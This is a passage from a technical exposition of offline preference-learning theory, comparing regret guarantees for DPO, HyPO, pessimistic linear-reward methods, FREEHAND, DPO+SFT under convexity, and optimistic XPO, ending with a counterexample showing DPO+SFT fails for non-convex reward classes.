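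For DPO, they prove that the data must cover every policy. Suppose there are three responses, π_ref produces only two of them, and DPO's implicit reward is only 0.01 too low on each of those two. DPO then assigns the two responses e^(−0.01/β) times their optimal probabilities and the third response the rest, which is about 9.5% at β = 0.1. Since π_ref never produces the third response, the KL divergence from π_ref is infinite and the penalised value is minus infinity.

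That infinity comes entirely from the penalty. In the plain value J, this policy loses at most 9.5% of the reward range. However, the construction assumes that the implicit reward has the right overall level, which DPO's loss cannot guarantee. The loss itself puts no limit on the third probability, as the example of Liu and colleagues showed. The theorem also proves only that a bad policy exists among those that fit the data well, not that gradient descent finds it.

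RLHF does better than DPO because its reward model can have bounded outputs. If the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the trained policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as π_ref, whose penalty is zero. So β times the trained policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most the difference in their estimated rewards, which is at most 2R′. Song and colleagues use this to bound the regret by a multiple of the root-mean-square reward error. The multiplier is the largest density ratio among policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from π_ref. For DPO, the multiplier is the largest ratio over all policies, which is never smaller.

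This still requires much more than covering one policy. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and even the policies that RLHF can output may have density ratios of up to e^20, or about 485 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF cannot achieve a meaningful regret bound when the data cover only the optimal policy, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can have an exponentially large density ratio, but they leave the proof of a lower bound to future work.

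Their analysis also suggests a way to fix DPO. The RLHF guarantee would apply to DPO if it searched only among policies within the KL limit. Their algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), approximates that restriction by subtracting λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the DPO objective. Estimating this term requires responses from the current policy, but these don't need labels, and the method doesn't need a separate reward model.

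On summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per setting, HyPO raised the win rate over DPO's, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence from π_ref fell from 45 to 27 and from 69 to 49, respectively. Win rates remained below those of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. HyPO and DPO were also compared on two chat benchmarks, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with only its last four layers trainable. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before this training. The experiments support the claim that DPO drifts further from π_ref than it should, but they don't test the coverage theorem itself, since the researchers did not vary the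 coverage of the data.

### Pessimism with linear rewards

A guarantee that depends on a single comparator requires a set of plausible rewards and a way to find the worst of them. Zhu and colleagues obtain such a guarantee for linear rewards in five steps.

1. **Model.** The reward is r_θ(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩, where φ gives d known features and θ is an unknown list of weights of length at most B. For a language model, φ is usually the network with its last layer removed.
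2. **Estimate.** For each comparison i, let z_i = φ(x,a⁺) − φ(x,a⁻) be the difference between the features of the winner and the loser. The estimate θ̂ maximises Σ log σ(⟨z_i, θ⟩). This function is concave in θ, so standard optimisers find its maximum.
3. **Confidence ellipsoid.** Let M = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ + λI, where a small λ > 0 makes the matrix invertible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* lie in the ellipsoid of all θ with √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂)) ≤ f, where f is a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).
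4. **Worst case.** Let w be the average feature vector of π minus a fixed reference vector v, which plays the part of the baseline. The lowest value of ⟨w, θ⟩ over the ellipsoid is L(π) = ⟨w, θ̂⟩ − f · √(wᵀ M⁻¹ w).
5. **Policy.** The learner picks the policy with the highest L(π).

The ellipsoid in step 3 is long in directions where the compared responses hardly differ, because the data barely constrain the weights in those directions. The number γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all reward differences that the class allows. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0, about 0.2 at a difference of 1, and about 0.007 at a difference of 5. A smaller γ makes the ellipsoid larger, which is why this bound depends exponentially on the reward range.

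The formula in step 4 takes one substitution. Every θ in the ellipsoid has the form θ̂ + M^(−1/2)u for some vector u of length at most f. Then ⟨w, θ⟩ = ⟨w, θ̂⟩ + ⟨M^(−1/2)w, u⟩, which is lowest when u points directly away from M^(−1/2)w and has length f. The penalty is therefore f times the length of M^(−1/2)w, which is √(wᵀ M⁻¹ w). (The paper also limits the plausible weights to length B. Ignoring that limit can only lower the score, so the score remains valid.)

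The pessimism proof now gives the guarantee. Both θ* and the worst plausible weights lie within f of θ̂, so a plausible reward can underrate the comparator by at most

2f · √(w*ᵀ M⁻¹ w*),

where w* is the average feature vector of the comparator minus v. The regret falls like √(d/n) for a comparator whose mean features the data cover. If v is the average feature vector of π_ref, the quantity under the root is about half the linear feature-coverage coefficient from the previous section, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw.

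The choice of v can determine whether the bound is informative. In the paper's example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has a feature difference of (0, 1) or its negative, so the data contain no information about the first weight. The coefficient of the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks if v = 0, but is at most 1 if v = (1, 0), because the first weight cancels. The paper recommends using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

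No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues consider problems with more than six features in which the coefficient √(w*ᵀ M⁻¹ w*), taken with v = 0, is at most some Λ ≥ 2. They prove that, once n is large enough, every algorithm has regret of order Λ√(d/n) on at least one of these problems.

The guarantee protects against uncertainty about the weights and nothing else. Take the earlier example with one feature, the number of worked examples in an answer, where π_ref's answers contain none or one with equal probability. The average squared feature difference is then 0.5. Let v = 0.5, and suppose that θ̂ = 0.3 and f = 0.1. A policy whose answers always contain k worked examples scores

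0.3(k − 0.5) − 0.1(k − 0.5)/√0.5 ≈ 0.16(k − 0.5)

for k ≥ 1. It scores 0.08 with one worked example, 0.24 with two and 1.5 with ten. The penalty grows in proportion to the estimated gain, so once the data settle that the weight is positive, the pessimistic learner prefers answers with as many worked examples as possible. If the reward really is linear, this is correct. If people get bored after the second example, the pessimism offers no protection at all.

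### Where linearity enters

Linearity simplifies three things. It makes the fit in step 2 a concave maximization problem, so the global maximum can be found. It lets the same matrix M describe the uncertainty around every candidate θ, because the gradient of the reward with respect to θ is φ(x,a) for every θ. It also makes a policy's value linear in θ, so the worst case over an ellipsoid has a formula.

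A neural reward has none of these properties. Its likelihood can have many local maxima, and very different weights can compute the same function, for instance after swapping two hidden units. The weights that fit the data well then form a scattered, curved set, and a policy's value varies nonlinearly across it. Finding the lowest value requires a separate search for each policy.

Zhu and colleagues extend their estimation bound to nonlinear rewards with bounded first and second derivatives. The extended bound contains a term that is proportional to the bound on the second derivative and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term. For neural networks, they suggest heuristics from offline reinforcement learning instead, and they argue that the usual practice of keeping the trained policy close to the original one has a similar effect. Song and colleagues, however,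 conjecture that the KL penalty used for this is too weak to stand in for pessimism, though both groups agree that explicit pessimism works in theory.

### Variants of the linear algorithm

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the linear reward but judge a policy by its KL-penalised value. They do this because a policy that only maximises reward always gives the same answer to a prompt, while a generative model should also produce varied answers. A reward for safety, for example, is highest for a model that always refuses to answer. The pessimism proof still holds because the penalty depends only on π and π_ref, which the learner knows and can therefore use to subtract the penalty from the score exactly.

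Xiong and colleagues argue that existing offline methods need data that cover the whole space of prompts and responses, and they show that a conservative reward estimate avoids this requirement. They derive versions for both PPO and DPO. They say they assume linear rewards for clarity and that the analysis extends to general reward classes under standard complexity measures. But by their own description, using those measures amounts to assuming that the reward model has some low-rank structure, a relaxed form of linearity.

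The penalty in step 4 depends on a policy's average features, so it can't be computed separately for each response. A simpler method subtracts f · √((φ − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ − v)) from each response's estimated reward and then runs any ordinary algorithm on the result. The average of these penalties is at least the penalty on the average features, so the policy's score is no higher than before and is still a valid lower bound. The guarantee is weaker, because the data must cover the comparator's individual responses in feature space and not just their mean.

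*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) uses this kind of local penalty for multi-step decisions. Its algorithm, DCPPO, learns from people's choices in successive situations. It uses a model from econometrics that assumes people weigh the long-run value of each option. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it adds the estimated reward to the predicted future value, subtracts a penalty specific to that situation and action, and picks the action with the highest result.

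According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the regret bound for linear models is of order |A| · d^(3/2) · H² · e^H · √(log(dHn/δ)/n), where |A| is the number of actions and H the number of steps. This bound is too large to be useful for text, whether each token is a step, which makes e^H about 10^87 for 200 tokens, or the whole response is one action, which makes |A| the number of possible responses. The algorithm also has a kernel version, which allows infinitely many features, but the reward is still linear in them.

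One can also assume a linear form for the policy's log-probabilities, up to normalization. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares the two approaches named in its title using linear rewards and log-linear policies, in which π_θ(a|x) is proportional to exp(⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩). If π_ref also has this form, with weights θ_ref, the implicit reward of π_θ is β⟨φ(x,a), θ − θ_ref⟩ plus a function of the prompt. A log-linear policy class is therefore equivalent to a linear reward class, up to that function. DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences, and the confidence ellipsoid still applies.

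Song and colleagues use log-linear policies to explain why DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. In their example, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and π_ref gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the data compare only the first two responses, and the second is usually preferred. The fit then lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. If each weight moves by 1, the three probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both compared responses become less likely, and a response that never occurred in the data gets most of the probability. This is an improvement if the reward is linear in these features, but nothing in the data would justify it if the responses didn't share features.

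### FREEHAND: the worst reward in a general class

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the guarantee does not need linearity. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, defines the plausible set by likelihood and never refers to weights or features:

1. Find the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ in the class R.
2. Let R̂ contain every reward in R whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that of r̂.
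3. Pick the policy that maximises the minimum over r in R̂ of E_π[r] − E_μ[r].

The threshold ζ is a constant times log(N/δ), where N is the bracketing number of R, roughly the number of reward functions in R that n comparisons could distinguish. For a finite class, N is at most |R|. For linear rewards, log N is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

The argument that this threshold keeps r* in the set doesn't depend on the shape of R. For any fixed reward r, the ratio of the observed labels' probability under r to their probability under r* has expected value 1, because the labels come from r*. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds |R|/δ with probability at most δ/|R|. Summing these probabilities over a finite class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no reward in R has a log-likelihood more than log(|R|/δ) above that of r*. Bracketing extends the argument to infinite classes.

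Zhan and colleagues then show that every reward in R̂ must predict the labels almost as r* does, on average over the data. Inverting the sigmoid turns this into closeness of reward differences, at the cost of a factor κ = 2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max), the inverse of the smallest slope. For e = r* − r, the mean squared value of e(x,a) − e(x,b) over pairs of responses in the data is at most of order κ² log(N/δ)/n. The pessimism proof needs only one more ingredient, a coefficient that carries this error over to the comparator:

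C_R = the largest value, over r in R, of (E_π*[e] − E_μ[e]) / √(E_data[(e(x,a) − e(x,b))²]), or zero if that is negative.

The regret against π* is then at most a constant times

C_R · κ · √(log(N/δ)/n).

When the responses and the baseline both come from π_ref, C_R² is at most half the general feature-coverage coefficient of the previous section. It can be smaller because it compares rewards only with r* and counts only errors that underrate the comparator. It is also never larger than the L∞ coefficient C∞^π*, and can equal it only when the reward class is rich enough. For linear rewards, the result recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

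If the comparator is μ itself, C_R is zero. The gain of μ over itself is zero under every reward, so the highest-scoring policy scores at least zero. With high probability, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, with no error term. If the baseline is the policy that generated the data, this means training does not make that policy worse. If the learner has only samples from that policy, the guarantee includes an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

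The factor κ is the most worrying part of the bound. It rises from about 5 at R_max = 1 to about 150 at R_max = 5. The required number of comparisons grows with κ², so the wider reward range requires almost 900 times as much data for the same guarantee.

FREEHAND also covers problems in which the learner must estimate how the environment responds to actions. For such multi-step problems, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step of the comparator's behaviour separately is not enough. In text generation, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the learner does not have to estimate how the environment responds.

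### Why FREEHAND does not run at scale

No part of this argument averages two rewards or assumes a formula for the reward, so the class need not be linear or convex. The difficulty is step 3 of the algorithm, which Zhan and colleagues call computationally hard in general. For each policy it considers, the learner has to find the least favourable network among all those that fit the data almost as well as r̂. If it stops at a network that is not the least favourable, the policy's score is too high, and the bound grows by the difference. For a neural class nobody can compute that difference, so a practitioner cannot tell whether the bound is still small enough to be informative.

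They propose a relaxation that replaces the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty:

max over π, min over r, of E_π[r] − E_μ[r] − η · Σ log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻)).

The method uses one network for the policy and another for the reward. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the reward so that it scores the policy lower but still fits the labels. Each step needs new responses sampled from the policy, so the method is less simple than DPO. The gradients are easy to estimate, but alternating gradient steps on two neural networks may not reach the solution that the theorem assumes. Zhan and colleagues report no experiments, but cite good results with a similar relaxation in standard offline reinforcement learning. A year later, Song and colleagues described the algorithm as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

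### What linearity buys

| | Linear rewards | General class |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the reward | Concave problem | Possibly many local maxima |
| Plausible rewards | Ellipsoid around θ̂ | Every reward with near-maximal likelihood |
| Worst reward for a given policy | Formula | Search through the class |
| Size of the class in the bound | d | log N |
| Condition on the data | Cover the comparator's mean features | Finite C_R for the comparator |

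The statistical parts of the two guarantees are nearly the same. Both need a reward class that contains r*, a limited number of distinguishable rewards, and data that cover the comparator. Linearity makes pessimism computable, but learning from limited data is possible without it.

The theorem holds even when the reward class is neither linear nor convex, as with a finite class R of a million unrelated reward functions. Since log(1,000,000) is about 14, this class counts for about as much in the bound as a linear class with 14 features. One can also run FREEHAND with this class on a short list of candidate policies, by computing each policy's gain under every plausible reward and taking the minimum.

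Enumeration is infeasible even for classes much smaller than neural networks. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(16 billion) functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so this crude count would also make the statistical bound useless for any existing preference dataset. The statistical problem comes from the size of the class, though, and a linear class with a billion features has it too, even though its worst case still has a formula.

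Choosing a linear class provides the formula, but such a narrow class is less likely to contain r*, and without r* the first inequality in the pessimism proof fails. The score can then exceed the true gain, as it did for the answers with ten worked examples. A neural class is more likely to contain a reward close to the one people actually use, but the learner then has to search for the worst case.

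## How convexity turns pessimism into a simple training loss

FREEHAND is hard to run because the worst plausible reward depends on the policy, so the learner has to search for it again whenever the policy changes. Finding the best KL-regularised policy for a fixed reward r is easy, because that policy, π_r, has a formula even when r is a neural network. Choosing the reward first and the policy second would therefore avoid the repeated search. Liu and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. When the reward is chosen first, the pessimistic objective becomes the DPO loss plus an ordinary imitation loss.

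### The maximin objective and its guarantee

Let ℓ(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻)) be the average loss of a reward on the n comparisons, and define

F(π, r) = η · [G_r(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + ℓ(r),

where G_r(π) = E_π[r] − E_μ[r] is the gain over the baseline μ, as before. The maximin objective picks the policy π̂ with the highest value of min over r in R of F(π, r). For each policy, the minimising reward makes the gain small without fitting the labels too badly. A larger η lets it sacrifice more of the fit, which makes the learner more pessimistic. Apart from the KL penalty, this is the relaxation that Zhan and colleagues proposed for FREEHAND without a bound on its regret.

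Liu and colleagues supply a bound by weighing two effects of moving r away from the true reward r*. Let Δ be the root-mean-square difference between the reward gaps that r and r* assign to the pairs in the data. Such a reward underrates the comparator by at most C_R · Δ, where C_R is the coefficient in FREEHAND's guarantee. But it also fits the labels worse. With probability at least 1 − δ, every r in R satisfies

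ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r*) + 2s²Δ² − 3 log(N/δ)/n.

Here s is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid, and N is the covering number of R, the number of rewards needed to approximate every member to within a distance of order 1/n. The pessimism proof bounds the regret by the worst case of C_RΔ − 2s²Δ²/η plus the remaining terms. Maximising over Δ gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C_R²η/(8s²) + 3 log(N/δ)/(ηn) + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

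Liu and colleagues set β = 1/√n and η = s · √(24 log(N/δ)/n), with s = 1/(1 + e^(R_max))². The regret is then at most

[(√6/4) · (1 + e^(R_max))² · (C_R² + 1) · √log(N/δ) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref)] / √n.

This is a single-policy guarantee, and it does not yet need convexity. The reward class only has to contain r*, take values between 0 and R_max, and have a finite covering number. The KL term adds little, since the average log density ratio is at most log C^{π*}. C_R appears squared here but to the first power in FREEHAND's bound. Tuning η to one comparator would restore the first power, but only for comparators with a similar coefficient.

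The constants are large. With R_max = 1, C_R = 2, log(N/δ) = 100 and a KL divergence of 1, the bound falls below 1, the largest regret possible, only after about 180,000 comparisons. This number is partly due to a loose step in the proof, because the sigmoid's smallest slope is e^(R_max) times the s that Liu and colleagues use. With the exact slope, the factor (1 + e^(R_max))² becomes FREEHAND's factor κ, and about 25,000 comparisons are enough.

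### From the maximin objective to a training loss

The derivation of the training loss has four steps.

1. **Swap the order.** Replace max over π of min over r of F(π, r) by min over r of max over π. This is the minimax objective.
2. **Solve for the policy.** For a fixed r, the part of F that depends on π is η times E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Its maximum is β · E[log Z_r(x)], where Z_r is the normalising sum in the formula for π_r, and π_r attains it. The remaining problem is to minimise η · (β · E[log Z_r(x)] − E_μ[r]) + ℓ(r) over r.
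3. **Substitute the implicit reward.** Write r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r. The two log Z_r terms in the bracket cancel, which leaves −β · E_μ[log(π_r/π_ref)]. They also cancel in ℓ, as they do in the derivation of DPO.
4. **Search over policies.** Drop the term with log π_ref, which is constant, and minimise

ηβ · E_μ[−log π(a|x)] − (1/n) Σ log σ(β log(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β log(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x))).

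The first part is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is lower when the policy gives high probability to responses from μ. The second is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization, and Huang and colleagues call the objective DPO+SFT. The method needs no separate reward model, no sampling from the policy during training and no search for a worst reward.

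The cancellation in step 3 depends on the baseline term −E_μ[r] in the objective. Without it, log Z_r would remain, and nobody can compute log Z_r for language.

The baseline can be any policy that the data cover. Liu and colleagues use the distribution of preferred responses in their experiments. The SFT term then adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates the log-probabilities of those responses.

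The earlier example had three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. DPO put no limit on the probability of c. With π_ref as the baseline, setting the derivatives of the new loss to zero gives π(c) = 0.1 exactly, for any η and β, so the loss only moves probability from b to a. At η = β = 1, the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, which raises the value from 0.675 to 0.79. With the preferred response as the baseline, the minimum puts all probability on a, for a value of 1.

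Changing β in plain DPO cannot achieve this. Liu and colleagues point out that β only scales the gradient from each comparison, which always raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The SFT term adds a gradient in a different direction.

### Why the order makes no difference

The second choice can depend on the first, so for any function the maximin value is at most the minimax value. The two values can differ. Ignoring the KL penalty for now, suppose π_ref and μ each choose between two responses with equal probability, and the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the labels equally well. If the policy comes first, the worst-case reward favours whichever response the policy chooses less often, so the best policy is the even split, with a gain of 0. If the reward comes first, the policy can pick the better response and gain 0.5.

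Adding all the weighted averages of the two rewards closes this gap. The set now includes the reward (0.5, 0.5), and no policy gains anything under it, so the value is 0 in both orders.

In the general case, Liu and colleagues use a minimax theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1953. Its conditions hold for the following reasons:

- **The set of policies is convex.** The policy class contains every policy that gives no probability to responses that π_ref never produces. Mixing two such policies yields another one.
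- **F is concave in the policy.** The expected reward is linear in π, and the KL divergence, which enters with a minus sign, is convex.
- **F is convex in the reward.** The gain is linear in r. The loss ℓ is convex because −log σ(z) is a convex function of z, and z is a difference of two values of r.
- **The reward class is convex and compact.** Compactness ensures, together with the continuity of F, that a worst reward exists. This is the only item on the list that restricts what the learner's model can be.

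Liu and colleagues in fact assume slightly less than convexity, a condition called "convex-like". For any r₁ and r₂ in R and any weight λ between 0 and 1, the class must contain some r₃ with

F(π, r₃) ≤ λF(π, r₁) + (1 − λ)F(π, r₂) for every policy π.

The weighted average λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂ always satisfies this. A different r₃ also works if it fits the labels well enough to offset any higher gain it assigns to a policy.

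This freedom disappears when r₁ and r₂ both fit the labels as well as anything in the class, which is where pessimism matters most. No r₃ can then fit better, so r₃ must not give any policy a higher gain than the average does. With π_ref as the baseline, this forces r₃ to equal the average on every response that π_ref can produce, up to a function of the prompt. Otherwise r₃ would exceed the average on some response, relative to the baseline, and the policy that always gives this response would violate the inequality. For rewards that tie for the best fit, the condition therefore amounts to ordinary convexity.

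Liu and colleagues name two classes that satisfy the condition: linear rewards and Lipschitz rewards. A Lipschitz reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs, and the average of two functions with the same Lipschitz bound also obeys that bound. A neural network with bounded weights computes a Lipschitz function, but the functions that one architecture can compute are only a small part of the Lipschitz class and need not form a convex set.

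The whole Lipschitz class is convex, but it is too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The logarithm of its covering number N at distance ε grows like (1/ε)^D, where D is the dimension of the space of prompts and responses. The theorem uses an ε of order 1/n, so even at D = 1 the factor √log(N/δ) grows as fast as √n, and the bound does not shrink as n grows. Of the two examples, the stated theorem is therefore informative only for linear rewards.

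### Why the swap needs the KL penalty

The minimax and maximin values can be equal even when the policies differ. Minimizing the training loss gives a minimax reward r̂ and a best reply to it, but the regret bound applies to the maximin policy. In the example with two responses, the maximin policy is the even split. The minimax reward r̂ is (0.5, 0.5), and without a KL penalty every policy is a best reply to a constant reward. One such policy always gives the first response, which loses 0.5 against the baseline if the true reward is (0, 1).

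The KL penalty removes this ambiguity. When the two values are equal, the maximin policy must be one of the best replies to r̂. With the penalty, each reward r has only one best reply, π_r, so the best reply to r̂ is the maximin policy. In the example, this policy is π_ref, the even split.

This argument works for any β > 0, including the small β = 1/√n in the theorem. The worst-case reward provides the pessimism, and the penalty lets the learner recover the right policy from that reward. The penalty is usually meant to prevent overoptimisation by keeping the policy close to π_ref. Huang and colleagues show that it is too weak for this, but the argument here does not rely on the penalty to do it.

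The swap lets Liu and colleagues extend the regret bound from the maximin policy to the policy that minimises the DPO+SFT loss over R. The result assumes training finds the global minimum.

### Which averages must stay in the class

The proof averages both policies and rewards. It mixes two policies by choosing π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. These mixtures are always available because this part of the proof allows every policy supported on π_ref. The network that a developer trains determines the reward class R. If the network can represent the policies π_θ, then R is the set of their implicit rewards, and the proof requires this set to be convex.

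Averaging two implicit rewards does not correspond to mixing the two policies. Let π₁ and π₂ be the optimal policies for r₁ and r₂. The optimal policy for the average reward is proportional to

π_ref · exp((λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂)/β) = (π_ref · e^(r₁/β))^λ · (π_ref · e^(r₂/β))^(1−λ),

which is proportional to π₁^λ π₂^(1−λ). A convex reward class therefore means a policy class that is closed under normalised geometric averages. Huang and colleagues describe the requirement as a convexity condition on the policy class. They say that large language models don't satisfy it in practice, and show that DPO+SFT loses its single-policy guarantee without it.

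Log-linear policies do satisfy it. If π_θ(a|x) is proportional to exp⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩, then

π_θ₁^λ π_θ₂^(1−λ) is proportional to exp⟨φ(x,a), λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂⟩.

This is the log-linear policy with the averaged weights. It belongs to the class whenever the set of allowed weights is convex, such as the set of all weight vectors up to a given length.

The same class is generally not closed under ordinary mixtures. Suppose an answer contains zero, one or two worked examples, and this number is the only feature. Every log-linear policy then gives these three cases probabilities proportional to 1, t and t² for some t > 0. Take one policy with t = 0.01, which nearly always gives no examples, and one with t = 100, which nearly always gives two.

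| Policy | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| t = 100 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Equal mixture | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| Geometric average (t = 1) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

No value of t produces the mixture, because the square of the middle probability would have to equal the product of the other two. The geometric average is in the class, but it gives one response far more often than either original policy does, because geometric averages favour responses that aren't very unlikely under either policy.

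Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their log-probabilities, because log-probabilities are not linear in the weights. A network twice as wide could compute the average of the two networks' rewards, but it belongs to a different class.

### Two other derivations of the same loss

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the minimax side. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood but add a penalty on rewards that promise a high value:

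r̂ = the r in R that minimises n · ℓ(r) + α · J*(r), where J*(r) = max over π of E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

As stated, this problem has no solution, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers J* without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues therefore restrict R to rewards that average to zero under a fixed calibration policy. This policy serves as the baseline μ, and log Z_r cancels as before, giving the DPO+SFT loss with α in place of nη. They then show, again using convexity in r, that r̂ and its optimal policy form a saddle point, so the policy also solves the maximin problem.

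Their regret bound assumes rewards that are linear in known features, with weights of bounded length, and measures regret in the KL-penalised value. The bound falls like 1/√n and contains the coefficient of the comparator's mean features. It also contains a quantity κ_D, which measures how well the data cover the difference in mean features between the learned policy and the calibration policy. If the learned policy moves in a direction in which the data do not vary, κ_D² can be of order n, and the bound grows with n instead of shrinking. Ruling this out in advance requires uniform feature coverage, so the result is not purely a single-policy guarantee. Liu and colleagues' proof also covers linear rewards with bounded weights but has no such term, which suggests that κ_D comes from the proof method and not the algorithm.

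In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) start with a finite set S of explicit reward models that might be right. They maximise the KL-penalised gain over π_ref under the worst model in S. A small S may contain no good approximation to r*, while a very rich S leaves the policy almost identical to π_ref, because some model will penalise any departure from it. They prove that the solution is the policy with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π) among the optimal policies for the individual models in S.

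The theorem needs a convexity condition on S but doesn't include one. For the earlier rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) with β = 1, each optimal policy chooses its favoured response with probability 0.73, and the two policies are equally close to π_ref. Under the worse reward, either policy has a gain of −0.23, which the KL penalty lowers to −0.34, so keeping π_ref is better because it scores 0. The theorem becomes correct if S contains all weighted averages of its members, since the solution is then the optimal policy for one of those averages.

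The problem does not affect every method that Fisch and colleagues derive from this theorem. Their pessimistic DPO adds γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the DPO loss. Up to a constant, this term is γ · E_ref[−log π(a|x)], so the method is DPO+SFT with π_ref as the baseline. They interpret it as pessimism over all implicit rewards whose DPO loss is within some λ of the minimum. If the policy can be any distribution, this set is convex, because the loss is a convex function of the reward.

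Another of their methods trains the policy's implicit reward to match the reward differences of an explicit model, with the same KL term added. With a single model, the implied set contains every reward whose differences have a mean squared error of at most λ from that model's differences, and this set is convex. With an ensemble, the implied set is a union of several such sets and usually isn't convex. Even with a single model, the set may not be convex if the policy has to be a network of fixed size. The theorem describes only the solution of the objective and does not bound regret, so it does not establish how many comparisons the method needs.

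### Why optimism does not need convexity

The same loss with the sign of the SFT term reversed has a guarantee for general policy classes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) studies online learning, in which the learner can request labels for new responses. In each round, its algorithm, XPO, draws a prompt, samples one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, and obtains a preference label. It then minimises the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far plus α · Σ log π(ã|x), where the ã are the responses sampled from π_ref. The extra term lowers the probability of these responses, which encourages the policy to try others.

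This loss implements optimism, which scores each policy by a high plausible estimate of its value. The learner solves

max over π, max over r, of η · [G_r(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − ℓ(r).

Two maximisations can be swapped whatever the shape of R, because either order finds the best pair (π, r). One can therefore solve for the policy first, substitute the implicit reward and get the loss above by the same algebra as before. This also recovers the right policy, since any best reply to the maximising reward completes a best pair. A pessimistic learner instead has to swap a maximum with a minimum, and that step needs convexity. This difference explains the contrast between the two signs, which Huang and colleagues call surprising.

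Optimism clearly helps in online learning. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which the reference policy almost never gives the better one. As a result, with constant probability, online DPO without an exploration term stays at least 1/8 below the best KL-penalised value for the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. Cen and colleagues also reverse the sign for online learning, but their bound assumes linear rewards and grows exponentially in 1/β. XPO's guarantee allows general classes and avoids that growth.

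This solution does not work offline. An optimistic policy favours responses whose reward is uncertain. Online, new labels correct any overestimates, but a fixed dataset provides no new labels, so the overestimates remain.

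## What fails when the reward class is not convex

The guarantee for DPO+SFT relies on convexity only to swap the maximum over policies with the minimum over rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without convexity, even for a class of just two rewards.

### Proposition A.1

Their Proposition A.1 constructs a problem for every number of comparisons n ≥ 2. The class contains the true reward, both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a certain comparator has a density ratio of at most 2. With probability at least 0.06, the regret of DPO+SFT against this comparator has the following lower bounds, whatever the weight η ≥ 0 on the supervised term:

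- If β ≤ 1/(2 log n), the regret is at least 1/16.
- If β ≥ 1/(2 log n), the regret is at least log 2/(16 log n), or about 0.043/log n.

With a single-policy guarantee, the regret would shrink like 1/√n, because the comparator's coefficient never exceeds 2 and the class has only two members.

The problem has two equally likely prompts and four responses, with ζ = log 2/(2 log n):

| Response | π_ref | Prompt 1, both rewards | Prompt 2, true reward r₁ | Prompt 2, rival r₂ |
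|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | ζ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparator always gives a₀. The two rewards disagree only about a₁ and a₂, so they fit the labels equally well if neither response appears in the data. DPO+SFT may then return π_r₂, the optimal policy for the wrong reward.

The n comparisons contain 2n responses, so the probability that a₁ and a₂ are both absent is (1 − 1/n)^(2n). This is 0.0625 at n = 2 and rises towards e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 as n grows. The proof in the paper counts only one response per comparison, but its constant of 0.06 still holds when both are counted.

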